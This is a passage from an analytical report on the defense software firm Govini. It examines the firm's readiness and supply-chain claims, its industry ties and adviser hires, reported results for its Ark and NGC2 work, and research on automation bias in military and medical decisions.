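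The edition also found that nearly half of the parts it examined had at least one significant risk factor. Defense Daily's *DoD Materiel Readiness 'In Precarious Position,' Govini Scorecard Says* gives long lead times, poor supplier availability and foreign reliance as examples. The share depends heavily on the threshold Govini sets for each factor. A one-year lead time is a much more serious problem when the warehouse is empty than when it holds ten years' supply.

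Govini sells a remedy for the problem it is measuring, which is an obvious objection to its findings. Other evidence supports the general picture. GAO has documented how little the Pentagon knows about its foreign suppliers, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) found the largest contractors tightening their hold on the market. Govini's staff were also open about the COVID money when interviewers asked. But outsiders can't easily check the size of the risks, because the estimates depend on Govini's own data and definitions. The scorecard is better evidence that the supply chain has weak points than of how many there are, and it can't show that Ark is the best way to fix them.

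The same caution applies to Govini's newer claim that the country spends $700 million a day on readiness. The figure comes from *The defense readiness gap*, a study that Govini commissioned from Oliver Wyman, which says its conclusions are independent. The study divides about $250 billion a year by 365. That sum includes military construction and new equipment, so much of it isn't readiness spending in the usual sense of keeping existing equipment ready. The study also says that 30 more "ready days" a year could be worth about $20 billion, roughly 30 days of the same spending. This is an estimate of what the time is worth, not a forecast of savings for the Pentagon.

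### Boards, rankings and coalitions

Govini has several kinds of connection to the rest of the industry, and some are much closer than others.

| Kind of tie | Govini's connection |
|---|---|
| Board seats | National Defense Industrial Association; National Defense University Foundation |
| Advisory role | Reagan Institute's program on the national security innovation base |
| Ranking | 18th on the Silicon Valley Defense Group's 2026 list |
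| Contract team | Anduril's team for NGC2 |
| Coalition membership | Unconfirmed |
| Lobbying filings | Unconfirmed |

Murphy Dougherty holds board seats, including one at the National Defense Industrial Association, and an advisory role at the Reagan Institute, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tara Murphy Dougherty*. The association also represents the prime contractors, so her seat doesn't place Govini in a camp opposed to them. The advisory role gives her a more direct way to influence the debate, because the Reagan Institute grades the country's defense innovation each year and its advisers helped shape the findings and recommendations of its *2026 NSIB Report Card* (2026).

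The Silicon Valley Defense Group, which promotes ties between technology companies and the military, ranks 100 venture-backed firms by momentum. A firm doesn't need a relationship with the group to be ranked. Govini (2026) announced that it had risen 79 places to 18th, the largest climb of the year. Bain Capital's investment a few months earlier may have helped.

The Software in Defense Coalition has lobbied for one of the changes described above, writing to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2023 that the Pentagon was not making full use of other transaction agreements. Murphy Dougherty had argued for more flexible contracts a year earlier, but it is unclear whether Govini belongs to the coalition or to the Alliance for Commercial Technology in Government, another group in the same field.

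Palantir and Anduril formed a consortium of their own in December 2024. They planned to use Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's AIP and Maven to save battlefield data that the military was discarding and prepare it for training AI models. DefenseScoop's *Palantir, Anduril form new alliance to merge AI capabilities for defense customers* reported that other companies might be invited later but named no third member. Govini joined both firms seven months later on the NGC2 team, a group of suppliers working on one Army contract, but that isn't evidence that Govini belonged to the consortium.

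### Retired generals as advisers

In June 2026 Govini hired James Rainey, a retired general who had led Army Futures Command when it was responsible for modernizing the Army. *James Rainey Joins Govini as Strategic Adviser* (Smith, 2026) reported that Rainey would help the company's executives match new technology to what soldiers need. Rainey said the job let him work on the same problem from the industry's side. Two days earlier, Govini had announced that it had hired Tom Miller, a retired lieutenant general who had been the Air Force's senior logistics officer (Smith, 2026, *Govini Appoints Tom Miller as Senior Adviser*).

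Rainey had been closely involved with NGC2, the Army's battlefield software program. Murphy Dougherty recalled in December 2025 that she had discussed it with him almost three years earlier, when he wanted companies to help the Army rethink command and control from scratch. Rainey still led Army Futures Command when the Army chose Anduril's team in July 2025. Defense News quoted his praise for the award and listed Govini among the partners Anduril named. On June 29, 2026, 19 days after Govini announced Rainey's appointment, Air (2026) reported that the Army had extended the company's work on the program. None of this shows that Rainey picked Govini for the team or had any part in the extension.

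Federal law allows such moves but limits what a former officer can do afterward. Retired generals may never represent a company to the government on a specific contract they worked on personally and substantially while in uniform. For two years, the same ban covers contracts they were responsible for in their last year of service. Three- and four-star generals also may not lobby the Pentagon for two years after retiring. Rainey was still in command in July 2025, so his lobbying ban lasts until at least July 2027. He can be paid to advise Govini on its products and strategy in the meantime, and there is no public sign that he or Miller has broken any of these rules.

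The case for hiring retired officers is that they know the work. A former logistics chief can tell a software company which reports a maintenance depot ignores, and few people outside the military could. In *Profits of War*, the critics Hartung and Semler count the revolving door among the arms industry's standard tools of influence, along with lobbying and campaign donations. They note that former officials now also join venture capital firms that invest in military technology. Critics also worry that officers hoping for a job may favor a possible employer before they retire. Waiting periods do little to prevent this. People also move from industry into government. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army who spoke at Govini's 2026 summit, used to work for Anduril.

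### Lobbying money

In July 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists tried to measure the newer firms' influence by examining nine AI companies that had recent awards from the Pentagon's chief AI office or owned a large stake in a company that did. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose about 60% between 2022 and 2024.

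The article doesn't list the nine companies or mention Govini, so these figures don't show what Govini spent. Lobbying totals would still leave out most of what Govini is known to do, since companies generally don't have to report conferences, articles or published research as lobbying. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a broader kind of influence, in which technology executives increasingly help make acquisition policy.

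The industry answers that it must press for change because the existing rules protect its larger competitors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says the current system locks founders out. The Bulletin's own comparison and the contract figures give this some support. The Bulletin found that the nine companies still spend far less on political influence than the five largest primes. Federal obligations to venture- and private-equity-backed national security companies rose 22% in fiscal 2025, to $4.3 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY '25* (2026). That is less than 1% of the $521 billion the Pentagon committed to contracts that year, although the $4.3 billion excludes Palantir, which is publicly traded. The newer firms have so far been more successful at changing the rules than at taking business from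 the primes.

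## Field results and criticism of AI-supported military decisions

Most of the published evidence that Ark works comes from Govini, which reports on its website that its software sped up several customers' work. Neither GAO nor the Pentagon's testing office appears to have published an evaluation of Ark. The best available checks are to compare Govini's claims with one another and with auditors' findings on similar tools.

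### The results Govini reports

| Customer | Reported change | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navy office for smaller warships | Risk analysis cut from 12 people over several days to one person in minutes | Number of analyses, error rate |
| Defense Contract Management Agency | Vendor checks cut from 120 hours to under 24 | Whether these are working hours, quality of the checks |
| Army sustainment command | 610 days of downtime saved a year | Size of the fleet, method of estimating |
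| Air Force E-3 program | Fleet readiness up from 25% to 44% | Dates, other causes |
| Unnamed aircraft carrier | Weekly report cut from 300 staff-hours to seven minutes | Time spent on setup and checking |

The Navy analysis estimates whether late materials will delay work on a ship, so the office can find a substitute or postpone the job. Air advertises a 92% cut in manpower on its home page, which is the drop from 12 people to one. On its maintenance page, Air quotes the Navy office as praising a "powerful demonstration" and recommending that the Navy pay for a pilot program, so the 92% figure seems to come from a demonstration, before any wider use. The same page shows the E-3's rise in readiness above a caption about the Navy's 12-person team, apparently by mistake.

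Air's *Acquisition and Production* reports that the time for vendor checks fell from 120 hours to under 24, with an "annual impact at scale" of $700 million to $2.3 billion. It doesn't explain how the company calculated the impact or whether the figure means money saved. On its supply chain page, Air reports that the software shortens vendor checks from a year to two months. The two reported reductions in time may describe different kinds of check, but Air doesn't define either kind.

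The Army's saving of 610 days of downtime is a modest gain for any large fleet. It is equivalent to having fewer than two more vehicles available year-round, which would raise readiness in a fleet of 1,000 by less than 0.2 percentage points. Air's *Logistics* calls the 610 days an estimate, while an August 2026 copy of Air's home page presents them as already saved.

The company has described the same command's readiness both as an achievement and as a forecast. In July 2026, Air's *Enterprise Readiness* listed 90% equipment readiness under "Proven Outcomes". According to the August home page, the command "now sustains" that level. By November 29, Air had replaced this with a statement that the command "will be able to drive 95%" readiness. The 95% wording may also have been online in June, so it isn't clear which version came first. Either way, the statements don't establish what level the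 command has reached.

A rate of 90% would be unusually good. *The U.S. Armed Services Have a Vehicle Serviceability Problem on Their Hands* (Forecast International, 2025) reports that none of the Army ground vehicles GAO reviewed met the Army's 90% goal in fiscal 2024. The review covered 11 Army vehicles and seven Marine Corps vehicles, according to *No Army ground vehicles met service's readiness standard in FY-24, GAO finds* (Minadeo and Wilson, 2025). *Army is not satisfied with readiness rates, says service's undersecretary* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the under secretary of the Army was still unhappy with readiness in March 2026. One command could have done much better than the Army as a whole, but Govini would need to show which equipment it counted and how much of it was ready beforehand.

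The E-3 result is more interesting because it concerns working aircraft as well as staff time, but it is hard to interpret because the fleet is so small. With 16 aircraft, roughly the size of the fleet after recent retirements, a rise from 25% to 44% means an increase from four ready aircraft to seven. Finding parts faster could have returned those three aircraft to service, but so could a few overdue repairs that happened to finish in the same month, or spares taken from retired aircraft.

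Speed is the easiest benefit to believe, since software can search several databases much faster than a person can. Air (2026) reports that a supply officer on the carrier used an AI agent to compile outstanding orders for parts. The company says the order file reached 98% accuracy, above the Navy's 92% minimum, but doesn't give the earlier accuracy. If it was already 97%, the software improved accuracy very little, though it still saved a lot of typing.

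### An Air Force test of similar tools

GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) describes a 2024 Air Force assessment of three commercial supply chain tools, which it doesn't name. In the assessment, the tools' supply chain maps were 60 to 70% accurate. The tools also reported risks that didn't exist and missed some suppliers. An official in another program office told GAO that one tool showed so many unverified links between suppliers that the information was unreliable.

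Whether or not Ark was among the three, the result matters for Govini because tools of this kind draw on many of the same sources, such as shipping records and company filings. GAO's summary doesn't explain how the Air Force measured accuracy or how many of the errors were false alarms.

Other offices found the tools useful. One weapon program used a commercial tool to look for dependence on foreign rare earth minerals and semiconductor manufacturing. Another received an alert about a leadership change at a company with suspected ties to a foreign supplier, and used it to plan how to reduce the risk. However, only ten of the 65 weapon programs that answered GAO's questions said they had used such tools.

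Much of the problem is missing data. The Defense Logistics Agency hired a company to survey 63 suppliers about their own sources, and only five had given complete answers by the time GAO published its report. For the F-35 fighter, officials had country-of-origin information for less than 10% of the companies that supply components and raw materials for its parts.

### Govini's part in NGC2

NGC2, the Army's battlefield software program, has had much more outside scrutiny than Ark. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril and its partners $99.6 million over 11 months to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Anduril named six partners, including Govini, Palantir and Microsoft, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards ‘Team Anduril’ nearly $100M to lead NGC2 prototype*.

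Govini's software forecasts how much fuel and ammunition units will need and helps plan deliveries. It also handles casualty reports, medical evacuations, and data on replacing soldiers and equipment, according to Jamison (2026) in *Air to Continue Supporting Army's NGC2 Initiative*. Govini says on its AUSA exhibitor page that the software cut resupply planning time by 97% at an Army experiment in March 2025. The figure matches a claim on the company's own site that planning fell from 36 hours to under one. Neither page compares the software's plans with what the units actually needed.

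On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, wrote in an internal memo that the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system should be treated as "very high risk". The Army could not control what users saw, track what they did or verify that the software was secure. Any authorized user could open all the applications and data, including classified information they didn't need. The system also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, BNN Bloomberg's copy of a Reuters report on the memo.

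Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of the process of finding and fixing weaknesses, and Collins (2025) reported that the Army had resolved them. Reuters didn't name the flawed applications or mention Govini, so the memo is evidence about the early system as a whole, not Govini's part of it.

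The memo is also more than a year old. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used the whole system, including Govini's software, in Ivy Mass, an exercise with simulated cyberattacks and electronic jamming. The next month the Army chose Anduril to lead work on the common data layer, which supplies data to the applications. Its partners are Palantir and Raft, another software company, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Lockheed Martin, which had been testing a different data layer with the 25th Infantry Division, will now help install Anduril's there, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*.

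The decision probably helps Govini, whose software already works with Anduril's. It doesn't guarantee sales to other divisions, because each will have its own mix of applications. More than 60 companies now contribute to the program, and the Army says it will keep adding and dropping them.

The largest test so far was a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, with about 10,000 soldiers. Afterward, Army leaders declared the system ready for wider use, though the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called it "functional but not optimized", according to U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that some parts of the prototype might not move forward. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reported that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system because of poor connections, and that others kept maps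 on whiteboards while they learned to use their tablets. Monitoring software isolated an application that was behaving oddly, which suggests that security had improved since the memo.

The Army's testers were fairly positive about an earlier exercise, held in January and February 2026. They reported progress with AI applications and found the communications resilient, though the exercise didn't test them at full capacity. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), which summarizes the testers' report, raises more concerns about cost and schedule. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but it had no schedule showing which units would receive the system each year after 2027 and no estimate of the lifetime cost. Officials put the cost of equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone at more than $1 billion.

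None of these accounts includes results for Govini's forecasts. The exercises should have produced the data needed to compare the fuel and ammunition the software predicted with the amounts the division used, but neither the Army nor Govini has published such a comparison.

### When people trust the machine too much

Govini's products leave the decision to a person, as do most military AI systems outside some air and missile defenses. This protects against errors only if the person notices them. In several experiments, researchers have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

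*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. This pattern is worrying for an office that gives its staff a short introduction to a new tool, though the participants were members of the public with no military jobs or real aircraft at stake.

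In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images of enemies and civilians and asked them to identify which were which. They then had a robot agree or disagree at random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

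Training may not solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Half received correct advice from a language model on six medical cases, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Diagnostic accuracy was about 73% in the group given errors, compared with 85% in the other group. The doctors' task resembles a supply analyst's more closely than identifying aircraft does, because the doctors were professionals reading a plausible written recommendation in their own field.

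None of these experiments tested Ark or the people who use it, and participants used the AI only briefly. A maintenance planner who sees the same tool make the same mistake every week may learn when to ignore it, but after months of good recommendations the planner may also stop checking them.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Palantir's Maven system had helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. US officials quoted in press reports blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published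 its findings by late November.

Without those findings, no one can say how much Maven contributed. If the military's records still listed the building as a military site, officers might have made the same mistake without AI. But at more than 40 targets an hour, staff would have had little time to question an old record, and the software helped make that pace possible. None of these reports connects Govini with the strike.

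### Which criticisms apply to supply planning

The criticism about outdated information applies to Govini. Its software may search records in seconds, but the filings and shipping documents behind them can be months old. In that time, a company can change owners, a factory can close a production line and a warehouse can run out of parts. An analyst could therefore clear a supplier that a foreign investor bought after the latest filing.

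The criticism about speed applies less to most of Govini's work, because engineers test substitute parts before anyone installs them and procurement offices can usually reverse bad decisions about vendors. These safeguards are weaker in NGC2, where the software plans deliveries and medical evacuations during a battle. According to ExecutiveBiz, Govini said when announcing a related partnership that it handles only planning and prioritization, and that people keep control of vehicles and safety-critical work. This role differs from choosing targets, but a bad forecast can still leave a unit without ammunition, even when people control the delivery vehicles.

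False alarms are a bigger problem in supplier screening because most suppliers are harmless. Suppose an office screens 10,000 suppliers, of which 1% are risky, and its tool catches 90% of the risky ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, since Govini hasn't published its own.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky suppliers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound suppliers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

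The tool classifies 95% of the suppliers correctly, but only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave 99 wrong flags, and nearly half of all flags would be correct. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a buyer. In this example, a tool that flagged no suppliers would be 99% accurate and would find none of the risky ones.

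Automation bias can make both kinds of error worse. Analysts who trust every flag would turn away 495 sound companies, some of which may be the only makers of a part. They may also assume that the ten risky suppliers without a flag are safe. Analysts who have seen hundreds of false alarms may instead dismiss a real one.

Even correctly flagging a foreign part can lead to long production delays. According to GAO, a Pentagon official said F-35 production stopped for six months at a time in 2023 and 2024 after Chinese magnets were found in the aircraft. The Pentagon concluded that the magnets posed no safety risk and accepted the planes that already had them. Suppliers know that reporting a foreign part may stop their payments, so they have a reason not to report it.

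### Manual errors and the cost of delay

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that people make mistakes too. The Pentagon's older methods didn't find the F-35 magnets, which Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, reported. Officials learned that robotic arms on the assembly line came from a Chinese-owned company only when they visited the factory. Once the magnets were known, a Pentagon data tool helped the program check alternative suppliers.

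The false alarms also look less serious when compared with the work of checking every supplier by hand. By Govini's own figures for vendor checks, assuming they mean working hours, reviewing 585 flagged companies at 24 hours each would take about 14,000 hours. Checking all 10,000 without the software, at 120 hours each, would take 1.2 million hours. No office has enough analysts for that, so most suppliers would get no detailed check.

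Waiting for perfect software could also lead to deaths, because grounded aircraft can't evacuate the wounded or protect troops. In a 2026 presentation, Govini's research director cited figures showing that only 2 of 27 types of combat aircraft met their readiness goals in fiscal 2024 and that 55% of F-35s could fly missions, against a goal of 90% (Gebhardt, in *Toward an AI-Powered Logistics Grid for Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul*). The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, made a similar argument about NGC2, telling senators in May 2026 that the biggest risk was "not going fast enough", according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*.

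This is a good argument for using such tools, but they still need testing. Software can save time and still make more mistakes than the staff it replaces, and Govini's figures mostly cover time savings. The useful comparison is between people working with and without the software on the same cases. Anduril reported a simple version of this comparison in 2025, when artillery crews using its system fired 26 missions alongside crews using the old one. Govini could do the same for resupply by having two teams, one with its software and one without, plan for the same exercise, then comparing both plans with the fuel and ammunition the division used.
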